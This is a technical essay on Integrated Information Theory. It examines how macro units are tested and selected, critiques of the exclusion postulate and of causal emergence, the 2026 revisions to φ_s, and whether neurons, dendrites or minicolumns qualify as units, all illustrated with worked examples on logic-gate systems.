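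The square with strong vertical links shows why a unit has to outscore only what is inside it. A column scores 0.17 there and a row 0.67. A column can't be a complex, because each row shares a unit with it and scores more. But it can be a unit, and the system with the two columns as its units, using the same mapping as before, scores 0.92, the highest in this comparison.

### From cutting through units to testing them

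In 2016 Erik Hoel and colleagues reported that integrated information can peak at a coarser grain. *Black-boxing and cause-effect power* (Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi, 2018) extended the result to macro units that hide their internal parts and interact only through inputs and outputs. Its method did not require each macro unit to be integrated. It tested only the whole system for integration, using cuts at the micro level that often went through the macro units.

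Micro-level cuts prevent the worst cases. In the square without vertical links, a cut between the rows severs no connections, so the system of two columns would score zero. But these cuts conflict with IIT's claim that a system of macro units exists, from its own perspective, as those units and not as their parts. On that claim, a cut through the inside of a macro unit tests something that does not exist for the system. In the 2026 version, Marshall and colleagues therefore first require each unit's parts to be integrated, and then cut only between units.

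The change disqualifies some macro units that IIT researchers had used before. *A macro agent and its actions* (Albantakis, Massari and colleagues, 2020) studied a simulated agent that catches or avoids falling blocks. The paper grouped most of the 72 logic gates in the agent's control network into five macro units of 10 to 17 gates each, and reported that integrated information was higher at the macro grain. In the three macro units at the core of the network, signals run through layers of gates from input to output without looping back. A set of gates with no loops has a φ_s of zero, so none of the three could be a unit under the 2026 rule, however well it performs its function.

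### Searching for admissible units

Marshall and colleagues avoid circularity by applying the test from the smallest units upwards. This order matters because a unit must be compared with systems built from smaller valid units, and the validity of those units depends on the same test. Every micro unit qualifies automatically. Sets of micro units form the first candidate systems, and those that are maximally irreducible within can serve as constituents of new units. The new units then combine with one another and with leftover micro units to form further candidate systems, which may yield still coarser units. Because units may not overlap, the process must eventually stop.

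The search stops quickly in the square without vertical links. Of the 15 sets of micro units to score, the two rows are the only sets of two or more that qualify. Each row can be a macro unit in the next round, but any system that spans both rows scores zero, so no coarser unit can form.

Marshall and colleagues give the number of mappings for a unit but don't estimate the size of the whole search. One can estimate it roughly by counting the systems that a given number of micro units could form if every grouping passed the test. The last column of the table allows only single updates and leaves out meso units.

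| Micro units | Sets of micro units | Ways to group them into units | Candidate systems, counting mappings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 17 |
| 3 | 7 | 14 | 345 |
| 4 | 15 | 51 | 68,505 |
| 5 | 31 | 202 | about 4.3 billion |

The numbers in the last column roughly square with each added micro unit, because the number of mappings for the largest possible unit squares. Longer updates, meso units and the division of the background would make these numbers larger.

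The test removes many of these candidates, because a set that fails needs no mappings. In the square without vertical links, it reduces 68,505 candidates to 323. But the first round alone still has to score every set of micro units, and twenty micro units have more than a million sets. The number of possible cuts also grows, from up to 306 for a system of four units to almost 49 million for a system of ten under IIT's definition of a partition, though many of these cuts sever the same connections.

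In their larger examples, which have four and eight micro units, Marshall and colleagues scored the micro systems, chose one promising grouping and mapping by reasoning about the wiring, and showed that it scored higher than every micro system. They did not run the complete search, so their result proves that the finest grain does not score highest but leaves open which grain does.

### Whether exclusion follows from experience

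IIT's integration postulate requires a unit's φ_s to be above zero, and its exclusion postulate requires it to be higher than the φ_s of any smaller system within the unit. Without exclusion, IIT could still rule out the columns that have no links, but not those with links of 0.01, whose φ_s is small but positive. The case for the full rule therefore depends on how well exclusion is supported.

The philosopher Tim Bayne (2018), in *On the axiomatic foundations of the integrated information theory of consciousness*, doubts the claim by IIT's proponents that its exclusion axiom is self-evident. According to the axiom, an experience has definite contents and flows at a definite speed, with each moment lasting a hundred milliseconds or so. Bayne argues that the claim about contents is either trivial or doubtful. It is trivial if it means only that some contents are definitely in an experience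 and others definitely are not, since every theory agrees on that. If it means that no content is ever vague, a glimpse of a tiger seems to be a counterexample, because the experience need not include a definite number of stripes.

Bayne's objection to the claim about speed bears more directly on grain. The theory's proponents say that a moment of experience can last from tens to hundreds of milliseconds, so no single duration is essential to consciousness. People are also poor at judging fine differences in timing. They notice the order of the events they perceive, which need not match the timing of the experiences themselves.

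In the Brains Blog's *Symposium on Bayne*, the philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch replied that an axiom only has to be evident to someone who introspects, and that many philosophers who reject the axioms do so for other reasons, such as physicalism. She added that an axiom could gain support if experiments confirmed the corresponding physical postulate. Bayne answered that introspection shows what one's own experience is like and perhaps what human experience must be like, but not what every possible experience must be like. Mørch's reply doesn't address the tiger or timing objections, since both appeal to introspection. She granted that she had answered only the part of his criticism that relied on disagreement among theorists.

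Even if every experience is definite, IIT still has to show that an experience's physical basis includes only the most irreducible candidate. Moon (2019), in *Exclusion and Underdetermined Qualia*, points out that IIT's appeal to parsimony does not show this, because a rule against unnecessary causes does not limit them to one. Moon offers a different argument, which concerns the causes and effects of subsets of units in the 2014 version of the theory. If one subset contributed to an experience in two ways, say as red and as blue, the two qualities would overlap in the same place. If it contributed to two experiences, the experiences would overlap because they share a physical basis, much as a person with synaesthesia might hear colours.

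One could extend the argument to grain by replacing the two contributions with a neuron and its ion channels. The extension is weak for the case of two experiences, because two subjects might share some tissue while each has a definite experience and no awareness of the other. The argument works only if sharing a physical basis must affect what each subject experiences, and introspection can't establish that.

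So exclusion, like IIT's other postulates, is best treated as a hypothesis, in this case one that gives the theory definite borders and grains.

### Ties

A unit's constituents must score higher than their rivals, so a set that only ties with one of its parts fails the test. Ties between whole systems are harder to settle. Suppose the vertical and horizontal links in the square are equally strong. By symmetry, a system whose units are the two columns scores the same as one whose units are the two rows. If these are the two best systems, IIT provides no basis for choosing between them.

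In *System Integrated Information*, Marshall, Grasso and colleagues rule that overlapping systems that tie for the maximum exclude each other, and the search continues without them. A lower-scoring system would then be the complex. The condition for a complex in *Intrinsic units* is stricter if taken literally, because a complex must score higher than every other system that overlaps it, so nothing that overlaps the tied systems could qualify.

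Moon defends the same treatment for tied causes. If two candidates have the same effect, removing either one changes nothing, so neither makes a difference and neither exists for the system. Oddly, this reasoning implies that if two people each press a button at once, and either button alone would have rung the bell, neither person rang it.

Hanson and Walker (2023), in *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory*, found a similar problem in practice. They applied Moon's rule to an AND gate and an OR gate that feed into each other and got a Φ of zero, although cutting the gates apart clearly changes what they do.

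Hanson and Walker also showed how much ties mattered in the 2014 version of the theory, using a program that follows every tied option instead of picking one. The AND and OR gates had 83 equally valid values of Φ. A three-unit model of the yeast cell cycle had 244, ranging from 0 to 0.83. Earlier researchers had published one of these, 0.09. Of the ten published systems they checked, only one had a single value, and three had both zero and positive values.

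Most of this does not carry over to the choice of units. The ties arose among the causes and effects of subsets, which contribute to Φ, whereas current IIT selects complexes and their units by φ_s. If two cause states or two cuts tie, Marshall, Grasso and colleagues choose the one with the higher φ_s, and if φ_s is also equal, the choice does not affect the border. Only exact ties between overlapping systems remain. These usually need exact symmetry, which real tissue is unlikely to have, and Moon suggests that noise would often break ties in practice.

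Hanson and Walker argue that ties become more common as systems get larger, because the number of candidate subsets grows faster than the number of possible scores. For a system with n states, they count n! subsets and at most n⁴ scores. But a system of two-state units with n states has only n − 1 subsets, so their argument does not show that large systems must have ties.

### Small changes that switch the grain

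A less contrived problem arises near the threshold of the test. Suppose the boost from a vertical neighbour in the square is 0.046. A column then scores 0.0234, less than the 0.0237 of a single micro unit, so it can't be a unit itself. Among systems with single updates, the two rows are the complexes, with a φ_s of about 0.62 each. If the boost rises to 0.047, a column scores 0.0240 and qualifies. The system made of the two columns scores about 0.81, so the rows can no longer be complexes. Changing some of the probabilities by 0.001 therefore replaces two entities made of micro units with one entity at a coarser grain.

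These scores use the 2023 formulas. The cap on φ_s that Mayner and colleagues added in 2026 would lower the larger scores but would not change the two that determine whether a column passes.

Any theory that selects a maximum will sometimes switch from one system to another. When both systems are admissible, their φ_s values are equal at the moment of the switch, so the maximum φ_s doesn't jump, even if the selected system's structure does. The test for units does make the maximum jump, from 0.62 to 0.81, because the system of columns already had the higher φ_s but was not admissible until its units passed the test.

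*How to be an integrated information theorist without losing your body* raises the related objection that, on IIT's view of existence, a conscious system can cease to exist solely because something outside it changes. The top row is an example, since the links within it have not changed. The paper considers the possible reply that IIT allows for an "ontological dust" of minimally conscious, indivisible units. On that view, a complex never vanishes into nothing, because its units remain. But the grain would still change suddenly.

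Someone who accepts exclusion can also answer that an experience with definite borders needs sharp thresholds somewhere. How much of a problem these thresholds pose depends on whether brains ever come close to one, which nobody knows. If a brain did, IIT would predict an abrupt change in the number of conscious entities, or in what they experience, with almost no change in what the neurons do. Cutting systems at the micro level would have avoided this particular jump, because weak links between the rows would keep the two-column system's score low, and the score would rise gradually as the links grew stronger.

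## How coarser units can have more causal power than finer ones

A group of parts that passes the test is only eligible to be a unit. It counts as one only if it gives the whole system a higher score than any finer units can. It isn't obvious that this can ever happen, because the finest description of a system includes every detail, and a coarser one seems only to leave things out. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim used this thought to argue that all causation happens at the micro level, since adding macro causes would count the same causes twice.

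In a 2013 paper reprinted in Hoel's *Brain Organization and Information Integration* (2016), Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi accept Kim's ban on double-counting causes but reverse his conclusion. They argue that if causal power peaks at a coarser grain, the coarser causes exclude the finer ones. Their argument depends on how one measures causal power, and their measure, effective information, offers the simplest way to see how a coarser grain could have more.

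### Less randomness and less degeneracy

To find a system's effective information (EI), one sets it to each of its n states equally often and measures how far the probabilities of the next state differ from their average:

EI = average over all s of Σ_e p(e | s) × log₂ [ p(e | s) / p(e) ]

Intrinsic information uses the largest single term of this kind for the system's present state. EI adds up the terms for every next state and averages over every present state. It cannot exceed log₂ n bits, and as a share of that maximum it splits into two parts:

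EI / log₂ n = determinism − degeneracy

Determinism is 1 if each state always leads to one particular next state, and 0 if every next state is equally likely whatever the present state. Degeneracy measures how much different states lead to the same next states. It is 1 if all states reliably lead to the same next state, and 0 if, taken together, they lead to all next states equally often.

A coarser description has fewer states and therefore a lower maximum EI. It can have higher EI than the finer description only if the gain from greater determinism or lower degeneracy exceeds the loss from having fewer states. Hoel gives an example of each kind of gain.

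| System | Maximum EI (bits) | Determinism | Degeneracy | EI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four noisy AND gates | 4 | 0.34 | 0.05 | 1.15 |
| The same gates as two units | 2 | 0.78 | 0.006 | 1.55 |
| Six reliable AND gates | 6 | 1 | 0.6 | 2.43 |
| The same gates as three units | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

In the system of four gates, A and B each take input from both C and D, and C and D each take input from both A and B. The EI values are for gates that always come on when both inputs are on and otherwise come on by mistake 30% of the time. The chance that both gates in a pair come on by mistake is only 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so a unit that is on only when both are on filters out most of the noise.

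The six gates are deterministic and form three pairs in a ring, with each pair driving the next. An AND gate stays off whether none or one of its inputs is on, so three of a pair's four joint states have the same effect. If we treat each pair as one unit, each unit copies the one before it, and no two states of the three-unit ring lead to the same next state.

Grouping updates can help in the same way. Hoel describes a pair of elements that respond to a burst of two spikes with another two-spike burst. Their EI is 0.16 bits over a single time step, which is too short to contain a burst, and 2 bits when every two steps are grouped into one unit.

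The current version of IIT would not accept the units in the two AND-gate examples. A and B have no connection to each other, so the pair has a φ_s of zero and cannot form a unit. EI can't detect this because calculating it involves no cuts.

### Putting weak links inside units

In *Intrinsic units*, Marshall and colleagues give a similar system of four units enough internal wiring to pass the test. A and B form the top row of a square, C and D the bottom row, and all four are off. Each unit has a 0.05 chance of being on at the next update, which rises by

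- 0.01 if the unit itself is on now,
- 0.1 if its horizontal neighbour is on, and
- 0.8 if its vertical and diagonal neighbours are both on.

So each unit is roughly an AND gate that reads the other row, with a weak link to its partner in the same row.

| Candidate system | φ_s |
|---|---|
| One unit | 0.004 |
| All four units | 0.020 |
| One row, as two units | 0.044 |
| Both rows, each row as one unit | 1.004 |

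The four units score low because one way of cutting them does little damage. If the outputs of A and C are severed, noise from C alone can't switch on A or B, because their AND function also needs D, which is off. The cut therefore disrupts only the weak links from A to B and from C to D. When each row is one unit, those links lie inside the units and can't be cut, so any cut must sever the strong links between the rows.

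To work out the macro score, let α be the top row and β the bottom row, each on only when both its members are on. The procedure for building a macro table gives these chances.

| Present state | Chance that α is on next |
|---|---|
| Both off | 0.007 |
| Only α on | 0.026 |
| Only β on | 0.786 |
| Both on | 0.922 |

Both rows are off now, and the chance that both stay off is 0.993 × 0.993 = 0.986. If noise replaces the links between them, each row's chance of staying off drops to the average of 0.993 and 0.215, which is 0.604, and the chance for both drops to 0.365. The logarithm of 0.986 / 0.365 is 1.436. Multiplying this by 0.699, the backward probability that both rows were off before, gives 1.004. All three sources contribute to the gain, because α comes on by mistake less often than A does, the three states in which a row is not fully on become one, and the weak links no longer limit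 the score.

Tighter integration also explains why a coarser unit can score lower than the finer units that make it up. When both gates are off, the pair of AND gates scores 0.005 as two units and 0.788 as one. When both are on, the link between them is strong, and the two gates score about 1.67 by the 2023 formulas. The single unit scores only 0.90, and no two-state unit can score above 1. The same wiring therefore counts as one unit in one state and two in another, so wiring alone doesn't determine a system's grain.

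Coarse-graining, in which a unit's state depends only on how many of its parts are on, suits parts that all do the same job. Neurons and cells have parts with different jobs, and averaging over them would obscure what they do. Black-boxing instead defines a unit's state by its output parts alone. Marshall and colleagues illustrate black-boxing with eight units, all on, in two mirror-image halves.

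In the left half, A and B each roughly copy G, a unit in the right half. C, the left half's output, is usually on if A or B is on, and usually off otherwise. The fourth unit, D, is more likely to be on when more of A, B and C are on, and it weakly influences A and B. The right half works the same way, with E and F copying C, and G combining E and F. A signal therefore takes two updates to get from one half's output to the other's, one to reach the copying units and one to reach the output.

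At the micro grain, the best score is 0.135, for a ring such as A, C, E and G, which uses one of the two copying units on each side. Each half scores 0.030, but nothing inside a half scores higher, so the halves qualify as units. When each half is treated as one unit whose state depends on its output over two updates, the two-unit system scores 1.118.

The calculation depends on the rule about go-betweens, which lets A and B pass a signal from G to C because they belong to the same unit as C. If they belonged to a third unit, the procedure would replace their inputs with noise. D matters too, although the mapping ignores it. Without D's weak feedback, signals in the left half would run only from A and B to C. A set of units with no loop has a φ_s of zero, so the left half would not be a unit.

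Both macro scores are lower bounds, because Marshall and colleagues tried only one mapping in each case. There are 196 possible combinations of mappings for the two rows over a single update, and about 10^77 possible mappings for each half of the larger system over two updates.

### Does the gain come from the weights?

Critics of effective information (EI) argue that the macro level's gain comes from weighting states equally. In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson takes a system with eight states, of which the first seven lead to state 1 and the eighth leads to itself. Setting the eight states equally often gives an EI of about 0.54 bits. Merging the first seven into one state and setting the two resulting states equally often gives 1 bit. But the merged state is then set half the time, while the seven original states together were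 set seven eighths of the time. If the merged state keeps its weight of seven eighths, the macro EI is also about 0.54 bits.

This holds generally because EI is the mutual information between the present state and the next one, and merging states can never increase mutual information when both levels use the same distribution. In both AND-gate examples, only one of a pair's four joint states counts as "on", so consistent weights for its two macro states are 3 to 1 in favor of "off". With those weights, the gain in EI disappears: the system of two units has 1.15 bits and the ring of three has 2.43, exactly as much as their micro gates.

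Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, object to the weights for a different reason. They call the equal distribution extraneous because the system under study may never produce it. They also doubt that setting a macro state has a definite effect. Total cholesterol is a standard example. If its two components affect the heart differently, the effect of raising the total depends on the mix, and a rule that raises both equally only hides the ambiguity. EI can also favour merging states with quite different effects. In one of their systems, state 1 has a 0.7 probability of staying in state 1 and a 0.1 probability of moving to state 2, while state 2 has a 0.4 probability of moving to state 1 and a 0.5 probability of staying in state 2. Merging the two raises EI from 0.6787 to 0.6788.

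They also find that, for most systems, choosing the best coarse description and then running it for two steps gives a different result from running the system for two steps and then choosing the description. This is less of a problem for IIT, which computes the table for each update length from the micro table and counts only one length. But a macro table may still fail to predict the system's state two macro updates ahead.

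Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, concludes that the measure supports emergence only in an epistemic sense. On this view, a coarser model can be more informative for someone intervening on the system, but this does not mean that the system has extra causes.

Hoel and his co-authors deliberately impose equal weights separately at each level so that EI reflects the causal structure at that level. In a passage quoted by Aaronson and by Eberhardt and Lee, Hoel adds that the experimenter's interventions reveal "a causal structure that already exists", and that nature may sometimes drive a system in the same way. In *Consilience in Causation*, Comolatti and Hoel (2025) report that every measure of causation they tested gave a coarser description the higher score in some cases, especially where the finer description was noisy or degenerate, and that this did not depend on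 the choice of intervention distribution. This weakens the suspicion that the effect is peculiar to EI, but it cannot overturn Aaronson's point about EI, which is proven.

IIT has a further reply that a general theory of emergence lacks. From the perspective of a complex, its units have two states and no internal parts. Marshall and colleagues therefore set the macro states equally often, whatever that implies for the micro states. The 3 to 1 ratio comes from counting parts that, on this view, do not exist for the system. Anyone who already accepts IIT's account of intrinsic existence can accept this reply, but it gives Aaronson no independent reason to do so.

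One can still ask how much depends on it. For the pair of AND gates, let α be the single unit that is on only when both gates are on. Its chance of being off next is 0.9972 if it is off now and 0.0975 if it is on. With weights of 3 to 1, the calculation runs as follows:

- The chance level for "off" is 0.75 × 0.9972 + 0.25 × 0.0975 = 0.772.
- The logarithm is log₂(0.9972 / 0.772) = 0.369.
- The effect value is 0.9972 × 0.369 = 0.368.
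- The backward probability that α was off before is 0.75 × 0.9972 / 0.772 = 0.968.
- The cause value is 0.968 × 0.369 = 0.357.

φ_s is the smaller value, about 0.36. That is less than half of 0.788 but still some seventy times the 0.005 of the two separate gates. The whole rise then breaks into three steps.

| How one scores the gates, both off | Score |
|---|---|
| Two units, at the weakest cut | 0.005 |
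| No cut, but four separate joint states | 0.142 |
| One unit with two states, weighted 3 to 1 | 0.357 |
| One unit with two states, weighted equally | 0.788 |

The criticism accounts for the last step, a factor of 2.2, but the weights have nothing to do with the largest step, the factor of 28 that comes from leaving the gates uncut. In the middle step, a factor of 2.5, φ_s can rise although EI could not, because φ_s depends on the probability of one particular state, whereas EI is a mutual information. Merging the three likely previous states raises that probability from about a third to 0.968. A critic could fairly call this relabelling, since we know no more about the gates' past than before. IIT's answer is again that the three states are not distinct for the system.

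The macro units also score higher under weights that match the gates' behaviour, which addresses Eberhardt and Lee's complaint about an extraneous distribution. Left alone, the gates are both on only about 2.5% of the time. Weighting every state by how often it occurs gives α a score of about 0.03 and the two gates 0.002. With weights of 3 to 1 for each row, the system of two rows scores 0.55 instead of 1.004, still above the best micro system's 0.044. In these examples, equal weighting inflates the macro scores but doesn't change which grain scores higher.

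### When a unit becomes too predictable

The 2026 revision of φ_s does more damage to these examples because it concerns the property that made coarser units attractive in 2013, their freedom from noise. Mayner and colleagues consider a perfectly reliable unit that always keeps its present state. An experimenter who sets it to on, then to off, will find that it copies its own state. But without intervention, a unit that is on can only stay on, so in their view it makes no difference to itself.

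They therefore require two things. Intrinsic specification is the old intrinsic information, a measure of how strongly the system favours one state. Intrinsic differentiation measures how far it leaves other states open. For an effect state e and a cause state c, differentiation is

i_diff,e = −log₂ p(e | s)

i_diff,c = −log₂ p(c | s)

where p(c | s) is the backward probability. Each is zero when the favoured state is certain and grows as it becomes less probable. By the principle of minimal existence, a system's intrinsic information is now the smallest of four numbers, differentiation and specification on the cause side and on the effect side, and φ_s cannot exceed it.

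The two requirements conflict, so the score peaks at an intermediate level of randomness, and the peak rises with the number of units. Mayner and colleagues consider systems that favour one next state and spread the remaining probability evenly over the others. On the effect side, their formulas give a maximum of 0.43 for one unit, 0.75 for two, 1.21 for four and 1.54 for six. Grouping units leaves fewer of them, which lowers this maximum. Grouping also lowered the maximum under the 2023 formulas, where the maximum equalled the number of units and a perfectly reliable system could reach it.

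For the pair of AND gates, the outcome depends on how often the gates err. The table gives scores with both gates off.

| Error rate | Two gates | α, 2023 formulas | α, 2026 formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0051 | 0.788 | 0.0041 |
| 0.10 | 0.0054 | 0.626 | 0.0155 |
| 0.20 | 0.0060 | 0.393 | 0.061 |
| 0.30 | 0.0066 | 0.229 | 0.139 |
| 0.40 | 0.0071 | 0.103 | 0.103 |

Under the 2023 formulas, noise only lowers α's score. Under the revision, α scores highest, about 0.18, at an error rate of about a third, and it scores lower than its own gates when they are very reliable. Mayner and colleagues put the crossing point at an error rate of 0.096. Their formulas as printed give about 0.056, and the reason for the difference is unclear, but either way α scores lower than its gates below the crossing point. The dispute over weights also matters less here, because at low error rates α's score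 is set by its chance of staying off, which doesn't depend on how one weights "off" against "on".

The system of two rows shows that the revision can change the mapping as well as the winner. If a row is on only when both members are on, the chance that both rows stay off is 0.986, so φ_s can be no higher than −log₂ 0.986 = 0.020. That is below the 0.044 of a single row at the micro grain, so the published coarse-graining no longer beats the finest grain. If a row instead counts as on when at least one member is on, a single stray activation changes its state, and more of the noise reaches the coarser grain. The chance that both rows stay off falls to 0.815, and the cap rises to 0.296. With this mapping, the system scores 0.207 under both the old and new formulas, so a coarser grain still wins.

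That mapping has the defect that Eberhardt and Lee describe. "On" now covers two cases. If only C is on, A and B will both stay off with a probability of 0.90, but if C and D are both on, that probability is 0.02. The macro table averages over the two cases. So the best-scoring unit in this comparison has an "on" state with no single typical effect, and IIT has no rule against it.

The score in the black-boxing example must also fall. In a system of two units, a cut cannot reduce the probability of the favoured state below a quarter of its original value, so a φ_s of 1.118 requires that probability to be at least 0.56. The cap on the score is then at most 0.84. How far the score falls depends on how reliable the halves are.

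Mayner and colleagues expect macro systems often to have more differentiation than micro ones, because macro units inherit noise from their parts, the background fluctuates during a long update, and many arrangements of the parts can underlie one macro state. They connect the need for a balance with evidence that brains operate between rigid order and disorder. Their expectation fails for α and the strict version of the rows, the two mappings that first made the case for coarse grains in the 2026 examples. Both are more predictable than their parts because they were designed to filter out noise. In real tissue, the winning grain therefore depends on how much randomness is left after grouping, which a wiring diagram does not show.

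## Whether neurons qualify as units

In IIT, neurons are a brain's units only if each one passes the test for a unit and the complex scores higher with neurons as its units than with anything finer or coarser. Neurons are the obvious candidates because much of neuroscience treats them as the brain's basic elements, but that convention does not count as evidence in IIT.

### Many inputs and one output

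A neuron receives signals from other cells at thousands of synapses, many of them on branching extensions called dendrites. The signals spread to the cell body and the start of the axon, the neuron's output fibre. If the voltage there rises far enough, the neuron fires a spike, a brief pulse that travels along the axon to other cells.

In *Black-boxing and cause-effect power*, Marshall and colleagues drew a schematic neuron whose synapses pass signals to a cell body, which passes them to the axon hillock, where the axon begins. Only the hillock sends output to other neurons. Beside this diagram, they drew the same neuron as one macro unit with three inputs and one output, each either a spike or no spike.

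A neuron suits this treatment well. Its many parts all contribute to one output that can be read as on or off. Its membrane separates its parts from those of its neighbours, which helps satisfy the rule that two units may not share constituents. The neuron also contains what Marshall and colleagues call causal bottlenecks, places where a part with few outputs feeds a part with few inputs. Treating the neuron as one unit keeps the cuts from falling on these weak links.

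They calculated Φ only for networks of logic gates, not for the schematic neuron itself, and they used the 2014 version of the theory, which selected complexes by Φ rather than φ_s. In one network, three XOR gates, each on when exactly one of its two inputs is on, connect through six relay gates that copy a signal and so delay it. With all nine gates as units, Φ is 0.25. When each XOR gate and its two relays form one unit that updates every two steps, Φ is 1.875. A single relay has no effect of its own on the gate it feeds, because the gate's next state depends entirely on the other relay. In the coarser system, pairs of units have joint causes and joint effects that overlap, so any cut damages all of these causes and effects.

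A larger network has 55 NOR gates, each on only when all its inputs are off, in five groups of 11.

| Units | Number of units | Updates per unit | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOR gates | 55 | 1 | 0.453 |
| AND and OR units | 20 | 2 | 0.080 |
| Majority units, one per group | 5 | 4 | 2.333 |

The score falls and then rises to five times its starting value. So a drop in score from ion channels to synapses would not show that the finer grain has the highest score. All three rows are local peaks, meaning they score higher than the systems most similar to them, but only the highest peak counts for consciousness. In *Intrinsic units*, Marshall and colleagues expect local peaks in the brain at many levels, perhaps including proteins, synapses and neurons, and suggest that these are the levels neuroscientists find useful to study. We would therefore expect neurons to be useful to neuroscience even if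 they were only one peak among several.

The 2018 paper also analyzes a model of eight proteins that control cell division in fission yeast. The researchers tried 124,176 ways of grouping the proteins into output-defined units over two to four updates. In a typical state, only about 0.22% of these had any integrated information. Five local peaks lasted through the whole division cycle. One was the set of eight single proteins, and the other four were coarser groupings.

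### The signal has to come back

The schematic neuron, as drawn, would fail the 2026 test for a unit. Signals run from the synapses to the hillock and never return, so the parts together have zero integrated information. The XOR gates with their relays and the groups of 11 NOR gates have the same defect, so the macro units selected in 2018 no longer qualify.

Real neurons have loops. A spike that starts in the axon also travels back into the dendrites, where it affects much of their processing, according to the 2024 review *A dendrite is a dendrite is a dendrite*. Under IIT, whether a neuron qualifies as a unit depends on how strong this returning signal is compared with the links inside each part of the neuron.

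An invented cell with two parts, a dendrite and a hillock, illustrates the comparison. Both parts are off, and all inputs from other cells stay off. The hillock's chance of being on at the next update is 0.95 if the dendrite is on now and 0.05 if it is off. The dendrite's chance is 0.05 when both parts are off. This chance rises by one amount if the hillock is on, representing the returning spike, and by another if the dendrite itself is on, representing a local response that outlasts its trigger. For single updates, the formulas give these values of φ_s.

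| Rise from returning spike | Rise from dendrite's own state | Dendrite alone, 2023 formulas | Dendrite alone, 2026 formulas | Both parts, either version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.039 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.157 | 0.074 | 0.040 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.176 | 0.074 | 0.143 |

The hillock alone always scores zero, because it has no effect on itself. In the second row the cell barely qualifies as a unit, because φ_s reflects the weaker link, and the returning link is one-ninth as strong as the forward one. In the third row the dendrite keeps its own state and becomes more irreducible than the cell that contains it, so the cell fails. In the last row the cell fails under the theory's 2023 formulas but qualifies under the revised ones, which lower the dendrite's score because it is so likely to stay off.

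A real neuron also has to outscore its molecules. Suppose a molecule has two states and stays in its current state with probability 0.95. Alone, it would score 0.88 by the 2023 formulas, far more than any cell in the table. The 2026 cap reduces this to 0.074. But a molecule made of many tightly bound atoms could score higher than a single two-state part can, and its bonds would leave few places where a cut would lose little. A whole cell has many such places. If its constituents included every molecule in it, its φ_s could be no more than the tiny amount lost by cutting off the least connected molecule.

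The unit need not include every molecule, however. Micro units that would lower the score can stay in the background, where they may still carry the unit's influence. The qualifying unit might then be a selection of channels and receptors that leaves out most of the cell. IIT also keeps a unit's constituents fixed throughout an update, but sodium ions enter a real neuron and potassium ions leave it every time it fires. If the micro units are particles, the particles inside the cell are not exactly the same at the start and end of an update.

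A neuron that doesn't qualify as a unit when built directly from its molecules might qualify when built from meso units. The two-row system in *Intrinsic units* shows how this could work. Its four micro units score less together than either row does, so they cannot form one unit directly. When each row counts as one unit, the system outscores either row, even under the revised formulas. The two rows could then form a single coarser unit, unless another system inside it scores higher. In a neuron, channels and receptors might form synapses or stretches of dendrite, and these might form the cell. Each level would have to pass the test, and nobody has shown that any of them does.

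### Dendrites that compute

Dendritic branches are serious candidates for units in place of the whole cell. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (2025) describes a 2020 study in which Gidon and colleagues recorded simultaneously from the cell body and the apical dendrite of human pyramidal neurons. The apical dendrite is the long branch that extends towards the surface of the cortex. The dendrites produced calcium spikes that were largest when a stimulus just reached the threshold and smaller when it was stronger. Gidon and colleagues then built a detailed model of such a neuron, in which the apical dendrite computed XOR, responding to either of two inputs but not to both together. The cell body acted like an OR gate, and other parts of the dendrites acted like AND gates.

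XOR is a standard benchmark because a single layer of simple threshold units cannot compute it, as *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information* (2026) explains. A neuron that can compute it has some of the abilities of a multilayer network. The evidence that neurons can do this is partly indirect, since the calcium spikes were recorded but the XOR operation comes from a model.

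Complicated processing inside a cell does not by itself count against neurons as units. A two-state unit may compute any function of its inputs, and the XOR gates with relays scored higher because some of the steps were hidden inside units. The graded size of the calcium spikes is also compatible with the two-state rule. If a large spike counts as on and a small one or none as off, the two states still capture the XOR operation.

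The evidence does matter for comparing a cell with its branches. Local spikes suggest strong interactions within a branch, and if a branch is more integrated than the whole cell, the neuron can qualify only through meso units, if at all. A network would also have more units, and so more possible states, with branches as its units than with neurons. The bottleneck at the hillock favours the neuron, because if branches affect other cells only through the hillock, a system of branches has a weak link at every cell, and grouping each cell's branches removes it. Nobody has measured, for this purpose, the quantities that determine which effect is larger.

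### Minicolumns and thirty milliseconds

IIT's proponents often use a coarser example. In *Intrinsic units*, Marshall and colleagues suppose the units are minicolumns, narrow vertical columns of roughly a hundred cortical neurons, and suggest that each might update about every 30 milliseconds. They base this duration on perception. People tend to see two flashes less than about 30 milliseconds apart as simultaneous, and a film shown at 30 frames a second, or 33 milliseconds a frame, looks like continuous motion.

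The choice of minicolumns is an assumption that no calculation supports. The argument from perception concerns only duration, since neurons or synapses could also have updates of 30 milliseconds. It doesn't settle the duration either. Two flashes might seem simultaneous because the eye and early visual pathways blur them before they reach the complex. And as Bayne objected, the timing of the events people perceive need not match the timing of their experiences.

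A minicolumn would have to pass the same test as a neuron, and it might fail if a pair of its cells with unusually strong synapses scored higher than the whole column. If the minicolumn passed, grouping its cells could remove noise, as grouping did for the noisy AND gates. Neurons could still be meso units inside each minicolumn.

An update of 30 milliseconds also weakens part of the case for neurons as units. Within one millisecond a neuron either fires or does not, which makes it a natural two-state unit. Over 30 such steps, its output could follow any of 2³⁰ patterns, about a billion, although fewer occur in practice because a neuron cannot fire at every step. A mapping has to sort all these patterns into two states, and whether the neuron spiked no longer determines which patterns count as "on".

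### The nearest measurements

Nobody has computed which grain maximizes integrated information in any brain. Researchers have instead approximated Φ for a few recorded signals or simulated cells, using earlier versions of the theory.

Leung and Tsuchiya (2022) came closest to a search over grain in *Emergence of Integrated Information at Macro Timescales in Real Neural Recordings*. They used electrical recordings from 15 sites across the brains of 13 fruit flies, awake and under anaesthesia. Each signal sums the activity of many cells, so they compared timescales but not spatial grains. They analysed two sites at a time, counted a site as on when its voltage was above its median, and estimated the transition probabilities from the recordings.

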